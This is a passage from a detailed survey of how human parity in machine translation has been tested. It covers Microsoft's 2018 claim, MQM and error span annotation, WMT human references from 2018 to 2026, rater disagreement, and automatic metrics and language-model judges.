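| Combo-6 | 863 | 76.5 (0.036) | 106 | 76.0 (0.050) |

On the sentence ratings, the from-scratch human translation was significantly better than both others. On the document ratings, its z-score lead over Combo-6 was slightly larger (0.134 instead of 0.107), but there was no significant difference, with only about an eighth as many items to detect one.

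This is the best single evidence against the 2018 claim, because it used an adequate sample and the same general kind of raters as Microsoft. The human lead of 0.107 is also no larger than the 0.143 in Microsoft's own ratings of original Chinese, although z-scores from separate evaluations aren't strictly comparable. Microsoft's finding of parity therefore seems to result more from the mixed source text and the small number of sentences than from its choice of raters. It is harder to tell how much context contributed, because Graham and colleagues did not test the same sentences without it.

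Combo-6 did match the post-edited translation. With this many sentences, the difference between them would probably pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.1 standard deviations. Graham and colleagues don't count this as human parity, because the post-edited translation started as machine output. But a company that already buys post-edited translation might find this comparison more useful than the one with translation from scratch.

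### The recommendations of 2020

In their 2020 article, Läubli and colleagues make five recommendations for testing parity:

1. Choose professional translators as raters.
2. Have them evaluate whole documents instead of single sentences.
3. Ask about fluency as well as adequacy.
4. Don't heavily edit the human translations for fluency.
5. Use texts first written in the source language.

Microsoft's ratings, new rankings and several years of WMT results strongly support using original source texts. The case for asking about fluency is also strong for this system, because both human translations clearly beat it. The advice against heavy editing depends on one agency's work. A client who cares more about style than completeness might prefer the edited version, which the translators judged at least as fluent as the first.

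Judging whole documents makes sense in principle, but it can reduce statistical power. If an article has eight sentences, rating articles instead of sentences yields an eighth as many data points for the same amount of reading. Graham and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they used in their own experiment, where raters score each sentence but see it in its place in the article. They also recommend planning the sample size in advance and reporting the number of different sentences as well as the number of ratings.

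All of these experiments tested one 2018 system on Chinese-to-English news, and most used very few raters. Graham and colleagues stress that their result applies to the system that claimed parity and not to machine translation in general. WMT had already started giving its raters document context in 2019. Professional raters are expensive, and Läubli and colleagues invite other researchers to find cheaper methods that are equally valid.

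## Error marking by professional translators

Microsoft's raters gave Combo-6 an average of 69 out of 100, without recording what was wrong with its translations. Läubli and colleagues later added more informative error counts, but these came from one researcher who marked 150 sentences. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) standardizes this kind of marking. European research projects developed it as a general framework between 2012 and 2018, and Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted it at Google in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) to compare strong translation systems.

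A professional translator reads the translation beside the source text, in the order of the article, and highlights each error. The translator then gives the error a type and a severity. The main types are:

| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Added content, missing content, mistranslation, text left untranslated |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, wrong level of formality, inconsistency, garbled characters |
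| Terminology | A term that is non-standard or doesn't fit the context, inconsistent use of terms |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale | Wrong format for addresses, currencies, dates, names, telephone numbers or times |

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it appears in an important place. A minor error is one that readers would notice without being misled. Translators can also record a personal preference as "neutral", which costs nothing. A major error adds 5 points to the score and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add only 0.1. With $M$ major errors, $p$ minor punctuation errors and $m$ other minor errors, the score of a segment (usually a sentence) is

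$$s = 5M + m + 0.1p$$

so lower is better and zero means that the translator found nothing wrong. Translators mark at most five errors per segment. If the text is too garbled to separate the errors, it scores 25, the same as five major ones.

Suppose a German newspaper quotes a manager: "Wir schließen das Werk im Mai" ("We are closing the plant in May"). The translation for American readers is: "We are opening the plant in May", she said. One translator marks "opening" as a major mistranslation, which counts for 5 points. The translator also marks the comma as a minor punctuation error, because American usage puts it inside the quotation marks. This adds 0.1, for a total of 5.1. If a second translator overlooks the comma (5.0) and a third marks both errors and a slightly awkward phrase (6.1), the average score is 5.4.

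This formula gives five slightly awkward phrases the same penalty as telling readers that a closing factory is about to open. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with a clear separation of the systems, so the weights don't measure harm. The MQM standard recommends a weight of 10.

### Marking the WMT 2020 translations again

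Freitag and colleagues applied this scheme to news translations from WMT 2020, with 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. For each language pair, they took ten translations of the text, including two or three by humans. Six professional translators per language pair marked errors, with three assigned to each segment, and they did not know who or what had produced each translation.

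WMT's own raters had scored the same translations from 0 to 100. For German these were researchers and translators. For Chinese to English they were crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese. Because the original raters differed from the new ones in both skill and method, Freitag and colleagues also collected plain ratings from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and from a separate group of professionals. The table shows the human translations and a selection of the machines:

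| Translation | Rank from WMT's raters | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human-B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human-P (paraphrased) | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku, best machine by MQM | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Online-A, worst machine by MQM | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
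| Human-A | not rated | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human-B | 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans, best machine by MQM | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B, worst machine by MQM | 5 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

WMT's raters had ranked Human-B, the second human translation from Chinese, last of the nine translations they scored. Professional translators ranked it second of ten, with 1.41 fewer error points per segment than the best machine, or roughly one fewer major error in every three or four sentences. WMT's raters had placed the three human translations into German first, fourth and last, but the professionals placed all three ahead of every machine. The two ordinary human translations into German had less than half as many error points as the best machine.

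Most of the change in ranking seems to come from who did the rating. Professionals who gave only a number from 0 to 6 also ranked every human translation above the machine translations, while crowd workers using the same scale did not. This result strongly supports using professionals. The 2018 experiments on Combo-6 had too few raters to establish it.

The MQM scores don't clearly show a larger human lead than the plain ratings do, although Freitag and colleagues say the lead is even more visible in them. The two scales have different units, so a lead of 1.41 on one isn't necessarily larger than a lead of 0.26 on the other. Dividing each lead by the spread between the best and worst machines makes them easier to compare. For Chinese to English, Human-B's lead is about 1.9 times that spread in the professionals' plain ratings and 1.7 times in their MQM scores. Plain professional ratings did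 about as well as MQM at showing which side is ahead.

The choice of weights doesn't explain the human lead either. If major and minor errors counted equally, Human-B would still have fewer error points per segment than the best machine in Chinese to English, about 1.4 compared with about 1.6.

Freitag and colleagues concluded that machine translation was still far from human parity. They evaluated systems from 2020, which were much weaker than current ones.

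### What the marks reveal

Marked errors are most useful for showing why one translation is better than another. A plain rating doesn't show whether a machine's translations are clumsy or misleading. In the 2020 translations, mistranslation was by far the largest problem. Machine translations into German had 4.3 times as many error points for it as the human ones, and those from Chinese had 1.9 times as many.

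Human translators added content that wasn't in the source more often than the machines did in both languages, and they also left more out when translating from Chinese. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators may sacrifice some accuracy to make a text read well, as happened in the heavily edited second translation of Microsoft's test articles. A publisher of contracts might therefore weigh the results differently from a publisher of magazines, and because the errors are marked, either can recalculate the scores to suit its needs.

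The error marks show that the human translations in German were about equally good in every article, while the machine translations were nearly as good in some articles and much worse in others. The machines tended to have trouble with the same articles. A system could therefore be at parity on routine news and far below it on an opinion column.

MQM scores from different evaluations are not comparable, because translators differ in how strictly they mark. Among the six who marked Chinese to English, the most lenient gave an average of 3.50 points per segment and the strictest 6.27, a difference about twice the human lead. This had little effect on the comparison here, because each translator marked all ten versions of the same articles, so strict marking affected every version. If different people had marked the human and machine versions, the result could easily have been reversed.

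### Marking without categories

MQM is expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. Many researchers skip human judgement altogether. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) found no human evaluation in 55 of 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

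*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cheaper method, error span annotation (ESA). Raters highlight errors and mark each as minor or major, without classifying them further, then score the segment from 0 to 100. The ranking is based on that score, not on a sum of the errors. The marking is mainly meant to make raters notice mistakes before they choose a score.

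Having the rater give a final score avoids two problems with adding up errors. An MQM score grows with the length of the text, so a paragraph with two major errors scores 10 and the same paragraph printed twice scores 20. Adding up errors can also count a single misunderstanding twice. One system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German using the verb for entering data into a computer, which also made the auxiliary verb wrong. The rater marked both words but could treat them as one mistake when giving the final score of 70.

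Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English to German translations from WMT 2023, 12 by machines and one by a person. ESA took less time than MQM, and bilingual people without MQM training could do it. It put 74 of the 78 possible pairs of translations in the same order as WMT's own MQM evaluation. A new round of MQM marking also matched that evaluation on 74 pairs. ESA gives a less detailed diagnosis, though. Raters can tag missing content, but they don't label other errors by type, so a span marked "major" could be a wrong name or a mistranslated verb.

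The new round of marking also showed how much MQM results depend on the annotators. WMT's translators had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new translators, also professionals with MQM experience, marked 0.53 in the same translations. Major errors made up 33% of the total in both rounds. The two groups agreed fairly well on which systems were better, but they would have rated the quality of any one system very differently.

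One argument for error marking in this experiment is weaker than it looks. WMT's MQM evaluation put the human translation clearly first, while plain ratings put it in the second cluster. Kocmi and colleagues count this against plain ratings because they assume the human translation should be the best. That assumption is reasonable when choosing a method for ranking machines. But a parity test has to find out whether the human translation is best, so researchers can't use the assumption both to pick the method and to interpret its result.

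### Several translations on one screen

In standard ESA, raters see one translation at a time. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues had professional translators judge up to four side by side, still marking errors and scoring each version from 0 to 100. Noticing an error in one version can help the rater spot it in another, and the rater reads the source only once. Scores also go up in steps of five, and each range has a description. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means the translation needs light proofreading.

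They tested ten English to Japanese translations from WMT 2025, one of them human. Disagreement in the table is the average difference, in points out of 100, between two scores for the same translation:

| Versions on screen | Time per segment | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement of a rater with themselves | Human translation's score | Best machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 20.0 | 9.7 | 75.5 | 80.4 |
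| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 19.0 | 14.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 17.0 | 10.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 19.0 | 8.4 | 81.1 | 82.5 |

Showing raters three versions at once cut the time by 31% and produced the least disagreement between them, so Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three. The improvement in quality was modest. Two professionals still differed by 17 points on average, and raters were no more consistent with themselves than when they saw one version. In a smaller test with one version on screen, clearer instructions and the new scale alone reduced disagreement from 15.9 to 13.4 points, though raters took somewhat longer.

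The main drawback is that a translation's score can depend on the other translations shown with it. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger version was on the screen. They consider this effect negligible because they chose at random which translations to show together.

The number of translations shown at once matters more for a parity verdict. The human translation came fifth when raters saw one version at a time and third when they saw three, and its gap to the best machine translation shrank from 4.9 points to 1.9. The difference may be chance, as the test had only 97 segments. But in WMT's own evaluation the year before, which used a larger set of texts and other raters, the human translation into Japanese came first. Professionals marked errors in all of these evaluations, but the results ranged from a human win to a clear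 machine lead.

### When raters disagree

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) gave every rater for a language the same set of translations to measure how much the raters agreed. Their paper, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reports this agreement as a correlation, with 1 as the highest possible value.

| Translation from English into | Raters | Correlation between raters |
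|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 |
| Russian | 6 | 0.36 |
| Italian | 7 | 0.51 |
| Serbian | 4 | 0.57 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 |

In a simple model, each score is the translation's real quality plus a random error by the rater. The correlation $r$ is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. To raise that share to 80% by averaging several people's scores, one needs

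$$n = \frac{4(1-r)}{r}$$

raters for each segment. This gives 20 raters for Maasai, 14 for Chinese and three or four for Serbian, while one is enough for Egyptian Arabic. WMT had two.

Raters' random errors largely cancel out over a few hundred segments, so a system's average can still be useful despite a low correlation. But noisy ratings, like small samples, make real differences harder to detect and so lead to more ties, which readers can mistake for parity. Lasting differences in taste are a bigger problem because they don't cancel out. If two of four raters prefer a literal style, replacing them could change which side wins. English to Czech had only one rater, so there is no way to tell how far the result depends on that person.

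The correlation also depends on how much the translations differ. Many systems produced standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and average scores ranged from 78.5 for the human translation to 0.9 for the worst system. Differences that large made it easy for raters to agree. In Chinese, most of the systems that people judged were good, and the remaining differences were small and partly a matter of opinion. Agreement will therefore tend to fall as machines approach human quality, even if raters are equally careful. Speech recognition had the same difficulty with doubtful words.

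For Maasai, the best machine translation scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation scored 9.6. Nearly all the scores were close to zero and the raters barely agreed, so these similar scores do not amount to parity that would help a Maasai reader.

### Safe, literal text

A translation with no errors scores zero under MQM whether it is merely correct or beautifully written. Error marking may therefore favour a machine that stays close to the source over a translator who takes risks, a possibility Kocmi and colleagues raise in their 2025 report. Fiction surprisingly received the highest scores of any kind of text that year, and they suggest that raters may give high scores to translations that are free of errors but fail to capture the author's voice. Another possible explanation they give is that they selected the hardest texts for news, speech and social media but had too few stories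 to do the same for fiction.

The paraphrased German translation from 2020 is evidence against a strong bias towards literal translations. Linguists made it deliberately non-literal by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last, but the professionals who marked errors ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that having to point to a specific error stops raters from penalising a translation just for being free. The paraphrase still had nearly twice the error points of the best human translation, although some of those may be for real mistakes introduced by the rewording.

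In a small experiment in the 2025 report, a translation researcher tried to give credit for style. The researcher re-marked 40 Serbian documents in nine versions, highlighting both errors and "rewards", passages that departed from the source but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Rewards made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, about 3.5% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and one other system, and 1% or less in most systems. The highest share, 5.7%, came from GemTrans, a mid-ranked system that also had errors in 9.6% of its words. When the researcher added the rewards and subtracted the errors, the human translation rose from sixth in the official ranking to third, behind two machines, though this reflects only one person's judgment.

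The same researcher found more basic faults in the official Serbian marks. Raters had missed nonexistent words and marked entirely correct passages. Some had marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for such translations ranged from 10 to 90. Someone checking the marks afterwards can at least discover these mistakes, which would be hard to do from a score alone.

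In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) argue that scores have become too vague for strong systems. They show an example from WMT 2026 in which most of the marked errors are matters of taste, and ask what it means for a translation to be 90% correct. They propose instead a set of difficult texts, each with rules that a translation either passes or fails. For example, a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" fails if it uses the ordinary word for a female nurse. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed this test.

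Such rules are far easier to agree on than a score, but this collection can't be used to test parity because its selection criteria guarantee that people do better than machines. A text qualifies only if at least eight of ten machine translations fail and the contributor's own translation passes. The collection is useful for finding out what machines still get wrong.

### Automatic metrics as raters

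Developers mostly rely on automatic metrics, which have improved since BLEU. The newer ones are neural networks trained to predict human scores. Freitag and colleagues found that almost all the metrics they tested came closer than WMT's human raters to the professionals' ranking of the 2020 machines. Proietti and colleagues (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, found that metrics can now agree with expert ratings as well as another human does, but they caution against reading this as parity. One reason, visible in the table of correlations, is that when two people barely agree with each other, a program doesn't have to be very good to agree with one of them equally well.

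A metric that agrees with professionals about machine translations may still misjudge human ones. Freitag and colleagues measured how closely metrics and professionals ranked the same translations, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When human translations were added to the machine translations, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for English to German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese to English. The metrics of 2020 could often rank a better machine above a worse one, but they underrated the human translations, which were better than both. They were therefore close to useless for testing parity, and newer metrics would have to pass the same check before being used for it.

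Developers can also train a system specifically to score well on a metric. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes metrics as susceptible to such gaming and less accurate for the best systems. At WMT 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers had used two metrics as a training signal, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Human raters often placed it lower, and they gave it 3.2 out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic, where it had also come first in the automatic ranking.

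## Yearly translation evaluations that include a human entry

Metrics can rank machines, but comparing them with a human translation requires human ratings, which WMT collects every year. WMT usually hires agencies to translate its test texts because many metrics need a reference translation, and it can then have raters score the agency's translation as another entry. The texts, the systems and often the agency change from year to year, so the human entry can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the machines.

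### Ranks and clusters

As in Microsoft's 2018 test, the organisers order the entries by average score and draw a line between clusters only where every entry above it is significantly better than every entry below. Here is an invented example with five entries. A difference must be at least 3 points to be significant in the third column, but only 2 points in the fourth, because there are more ratings.

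| Entry | Average score | Cluster, 3 points needed | Cluster, 2 points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine B | 88 | 1 | 2 |
| Machine C | 86 | 1 | 3 |
| Human | 84 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine D | 79 | 2 | 5 |

In the third column, the human translation is in the winning cluster even though Machine A is significantly better. No cluster boundary can be drawn between the two because each of the first four entries is too close to its neighbour. An entry can therefore be in the winning cluster without being at parity with the best machine. With more ratings, the human translation drops to the fourth cluster, although the translations themselves are unchanged.

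The number of competitors matters too. If a human translation were exactly as good as five of the machines and better than the rest, it would come first only one time in six. So it means little if some machine outscores the human translation once, but more if the same machine does so in several language pairs.

### English to Czech in 2018 and the claims of 2019

In 2018 WMT's raters scored an English-to-Czech system from Charles University in Prague significantly higher than an agency's human translation. They judged single sentences, so the result was open to the same objection as Microsoft's. *Transforming Machine Translation* (Popel et al., 2020) described the system, CUBBITT, and tested it again with context.

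Like Microsoft's system, CUBBITT was a Transformer that learned partly from machine-made sentence pairs. Its developers introduced a new training order, using long alternating blocks of human-made and machine-made pairs instead of mixing them. They then averaged the network's weights from several points in training, which combined what it had learned from the two kinds of block.

In the second test, judges who could see the surrounding text still rated CUBBITT significantly better than the agency at preserving meaning, but they found the agency's translation more fluent. In a separate test, most participants struggled to tell the two translations apart. Context had helped the human translation against Combo-6, so CUBBITT's lead on meaning makes the Czech result stronger than Microsoft's, although it still depends on one agency's work on one set of news articles.

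In 2019, the human translation into Czech was again ahead of every machine, including newer systems from the same university. That year's evaluation used new articles and different translators, and raters now saw each sentence in its document, so it's hard to say which change restored the human lead.

In the 2019 evaluation, Facebook's English to German system scored significantly higher than the human translation, which people called "super-human" performance, and the best machines tied with the human translations from English to Russian and from German to English. Toral (2020), who had led one of the re-evaluations of Combo-6, examined the resulting claims in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation at WMT 2019*. He objected that the raters saw too little context and had limited skill in translation, and that part of the evaluation relied on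 a reference translation. After running a new evaluation designed to avoid these problems, he rejected every claim except parity for English to German.

Even the 2019 result looks fragile, because when professionals marked errors in the WMT 2020 entries, the best machine system was far behind the human translations into German. The systems and texts were a year newer, so this doesn't refute the 2019 result, but such a large gap would be surprising if machines had already matched human translators.

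### Language models as translators

The systems of 2018 and 2019 were trained only to translate. A large language model is trained to continue text in many languages, and a user can then ask it in ordinary words for a translation. It can process a whole article at once and follow instructions about tone or terminology. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of that year's 28 participants used such a model, generally after training it further. The organisers added the output of eight language models and four online translation services.

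In 2024, WMT also stopped splitting its test texts into single sentences, so the new entries could use the surrounding text. Lack of that context had been one of the clearest handicaps of older systems such as Combo-6.

Human references were in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs that year. These included translations from English into Czech, German, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The exceptions were translations into Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best system overall and won in nine pairs. For 2025, Kocmi and colleagues report that human references were in the winning cluster for only 6 of 15 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system, ahead of the other models in 14 pairs.

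The drop from 7 of 11 to 6 of 15 is weak evidence of a trend, because with so few pairs it could easily be chance. Also, half of the 16 pairs that WMT planned to rate in 2025 had not been in the 2024 evaluation. The 2025 result matters more than the drop, because raters put at least one machine in a higher cluster than the human translation in nine of the 15 pairs.

The test texts also became harder, which should have helped the human entry. For news, speech and social media, WMT's organisers used a program that estimates from the source text alone how well machines will translate it, and kept the texts with the worst estimates. They took English news only from opinion pieces, because these tend to have a more complex style than reports of events. Texts that are hard for machines are often hard for people too, so the size of this advantage is uncertain, but the selection is unlikely to have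 favoured the machines.

The 2024 report treats the success of the human references as a sign that error span annotation works well. By that reasoning, the 2025 result would count against the method, which WMT used again for most language pairs.

### The human entry in the MQM evaluations

For some language pairs, professionals also marked errors with MQM. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked up where each human reference ranked in these evaluations from 2022 to 2024, two of which included two human references.

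| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
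| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

A human reference came first in five of the six evaluations from 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three from 2024. In English to German, the only pair evaluated in all three years, a human translation came first in 2022 and 2023, but neither of the two human translations was in the top five in 2024. The arrival of strong language models could explain this change, but so could worse human translators or different texts, since the comparison covers only one language pair over three years.

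The error shares in the last column are weak evidence of whether the human or the machines translated better. The 2022 reference for English to Chinese had errors in 86% of its segments and still came first. The 2024 Spanish reference had the lowest share, 19%, and came eighth. The share depends on how strict the markers were and how long the segments are, whereas the rank compares the reference with machines marked by the same people. Kim and colleagues warn against comparing scores across years, so they report only the rank within each evaluation.

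The 2024 ranks can be reconciled with WMT's official results, which put the German and Spanish references in the winning cluster. A rank of eighth only means that seven entries had better averages, however small the differences. Kocmi and colleagues called the best translations into Spanish close to flawless, and among such translations a few minor errors can separate second place from eighth. The two results also come from separate rounds of rating that used different methods, so the order of the entries may have differed.

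Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference is "no longer the best translation available". That fairly describes the average scores for the three language pairs of 2024, but it would be too strong as a claim about translation in general or as a claim that readers would notice the difference. Their main concern is that a metric that relies on a faulty reference may penalise a machine for a correct translation.

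### What a commissioned translation represents

A machine that beats a WMT reference has beaten the translation one agency delivered for one order, which doesn't show that it beats human translators in general. Agencies vary, and in 2024 different sponsors paid for different language pairs and used different agencies, so a gap in results between two languages may reflect a difference between the agencies.

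Before the test, the organisers tried to check the quality of the reference translations with a program that uses the language model GPT-4 to estimate errors. A perfect segment scores 0, and a single minor error scores −1. The Spanish reference averaged −1.4 and the Hindi one −3.3. The Russian reference also scored badly at first, but the agency improved it after the organisers shared the scores. The Hindi agency replied that its work was flawless. Months later, raters put the Russian reference in the winning cluster and the Hindi one in the third.

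Nobody rated the first Russian version, so the effect of the extra work is unknown, but the episode makes it plausible that rechecking would improve other references too. The check was not fully reliable, since it found nothing wrong with the Ukrainian reference, which raters also placed below the winning cluster. A WMT reference is closer to the ordinary commercial transcripts in Microsoft's speech test than to IBM's checked transcripts.

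The kinds of error in the references also suggest that more careful professionals would have caught many of them. In all nine sets of marked errors, Kim and colleagues found content that wasn't in the source, and in seven they found source text copied without translation. A translator who leaves a phrase in the original language has probably overlooked it, not failed to understand it.

Poor references don't explain everything, however. The Spanish reference did well on the automatic check and had few marked errors, yet seven entries outscored it. For German, WMT had two human translations, and the better one finished sixth. Two translations are a small sample, but if careless work were the only problem, at least one would probably have finished higher.

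The Hebrew to English human reference ranked first in 2023, but it was probably post-edited machine translation, so its success was partly due to machine output. The Chinese to English reference ranked below most of the machines that year, but that is not evidence that machines had overtaken competent translators by then.

A company that buys ordinary agency translation can reasonably conclude that the best machine translation systems now often match or beat the translations it pays for, at least as raters score them. WMT's results can't show whether machines beat a specialist with time to revise, because WMT doesn't commission that kind of translation.

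### Languages and kinds of text

Scores for individual language pairs vary widely around the average. In 2025 the best machine scored about 10 out of 100 for English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, and 94.5 for English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Different raters scored the two pairs, so the Bhojpuri result doesn't mean that machines translate into Bhojpuri better than into Japanese, for example. But differences in strictness alone can't explain a gap of more than 80 points, unless the Maasai raters used the scale in a completely different way. The human translation into Maasai scored about as low as the machine's, so the scores for this pair can't be used to judge parity.

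Results also varied with the kind of text, and speech was the hardest in both 2024 and 2025. WMT's organisers took short clips from online videos, 30 to 50 seconds long in 2025, and gave participants the recordings along with automatic transcripts, most of which came from Whisper in 2025. Speech recognition errors could therefore cause translation errors, and Kocmi and colleagues think this probably explains the low scores.

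For translation from Czech in 2025, the human translators first corrected the transcript while watching the video. The machines could use the recording but had no corrected transcript, so they had to handle recognition errors as well as translate. This comparison is realistic for someone who wants subtitles from a single automatic system, but it doesn't isolate translation skill.

Fiction scored highest in 2025, probably because the few stories used were easy to translate. The result is very weak evidence that machines have mastered translating fiction. All the English fiction came from the first two chapters of one amateur story, about 9,900 words, published online that April. The Japanese fiction came from two stories, from 1938 and 1942. In 2024, when the evaluation used four English stories, fiction was about as difficult as news and social media.

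How WMT weights different kinds of text can affect which entry wins. In 2024, social media posts supplied 53% of the English segments and speech only 11%, because WMT treated each line of a post as a segment and each speech clip as one long segment. A plain average over segments would have let short posts dominate the result. In 2025, the organisers made segment counts more even across the kinds of text so that none would have too much influence.

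### The 2026 ratings

WMT (2026) announced larger changes for its next evaluation. Raters would compare several translations side by side, and a new sampling scheme would let them judge nearly all submitted systems, so the organisers would no longer need metrics to drop the weaker ones. WMT also encouraged its human translators to post-edit machine output, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs.

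Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, calculated a ranking from the released ratings for 16 language pairs. It isn't WMT's official ranking, and they took part in the evaluation themselves with an entry called PseudoRef. For each document, PseudoRef used one of up to 26 candidate translations from seven models, which a program chose with the help of metrics. Their ranking has 44 entries, two of them human:

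| Entry | Rank, averaged by segment | Rank, averaged by document |
|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 1st | 1st |
| Human, post-edited | 8th | 2nd |
| PseudoRef | 13th | 20th |

A human translation in first place is surprising after the results of 2024 and 2025, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the human entries cover only six of the 16 language pairs and raters scored different systems on different segments. If those six pairs had easier texts or more lenient raters, the human average would be higher even if the translations were no better. Kanojia and colleagues therefore treat the ranking as purely descriptive.

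Comparisons on identical segments are more reliable. On these, the from-scratch translation scored 5.7 points out of 100 higher than PseudoRef, and the post-edited one scored 5.8 higher. In the six pairs with a human entry, PseudoRef also trailed the average of six strong machines, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, by about 5.3 points, weighting each pair by its number of segments. This suggests that the human translations were about level with the strongest machines, though the estimate is rough because the segments are not exactly the same.

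If scores are averaged by document instead, PseudoRef trails the machines by about 9 points and the human translations by 11 to 13, so people come out somewhat ahead of the machines. This is because averaging by document gives more weight to speech, where machines lost the most. Each spoken clip counts as one document and one segment, whereas a software document could contain up to 37 segments. Speech therefore made up 20% of PseudoRef's rated segments but 66% of its documents.

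Calculated from the published figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score was about 79 on spoken clips and 84 on written text, while the from-scratch human translation averaged 83 and 84. These averages cover different languages and clips, so a difference of a point or two would not be meaningful. Gemini's larger deficit on speech is plausible, because raters judged the translations against the original video, while the transcript that WMT supplied to the systems contained recognition errors.

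The two human entries also had different faults. Raters marked 1.22 errors per segment in the from-scratch translation and 0.81 in the post-edited one, but the from-scratch translation had slightly fewer major errors, 0.30 against 0.36. Post-editing may remove minor errors while leaving some of the machine's mistranslations in place. This is only a possibility, because the two entries were not rated on all the same segments.

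At least one automatic judge got the human entries badly wrong. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that gave the post-edited translations an average rank of 1.3 and the from-scratch ones 13.3. Its developers suggested that either the from-scratch translations were less polished or the judge was penalising them for departing from the structure of the source, but they couldn't tell which without human ratings. Since people rated the from-scratch translations at least as highly as the post-edited ones, the second explanation now looks more likely. Freitag and colleagues had found that the metrics of 2020 underrated human translations, and this newer judge seems to have a similar problem.

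This matters for the newest models, which have only been tested automatically. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent used two language models to score a range of systems on the WMT 2026 texts. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came first with 92.6 out of 100 and Qwen3.8-Max second with 91.3, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 89.5. The judges were V4.1 Flash itself and an older Qwen model. A third judge, from OpenAI, put the same two systems at the top, so bias towards related models can't be the whole explanation, but their lead over GPT-6.1 Sol shrank to less than two points. Tencent's comparison has no human entry, and a judge that marks down free translation could not be trusted to rank one.

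WMT now has less reason to buy human translations. Kanojia and colleagues used a simple measure of text overlap to rank 30 systems, first against PseudoRef and then against the from-scratch human translation. The two rankings agreed almost equally well with the one from human raters, with Kendall's tau values of 0.83 and 0.82 respectively. With this measure, a machine-made reference can thus be about as useful as a human one for ranking systems, at least in the few language pairs where they could check. But ten of their 16 pairs had no human translation of any kind, so the 2026 ratings for those pairs can't show whether the best machine is better or worse than a person.

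## Editing time, reader preference and live interpreting

Some companies and researchers measure what happens when people use a translation, because a rating out of 100 doesn't show how much work a machine's draft will save a translation agency or whether a publisher's readers will enjoy it. They time professionals as they correct the draft, count the changes, or ask readers which version they would rather continue reading.

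### Time to Edit

Translated, a company in Rome that sells human and machine translation, has the best-known measure of this kind. Its "Time to Edit" is the time a professional spends checking and correcting a machine-translated segment, divided by the number of words in the source. The Next Web (2023) reported an average of about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds at the start of 2023. Professionals take about 1 second per word to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes. The company uses the term "singularity" for the point at which machine drafts take no longer than that to check and correct.

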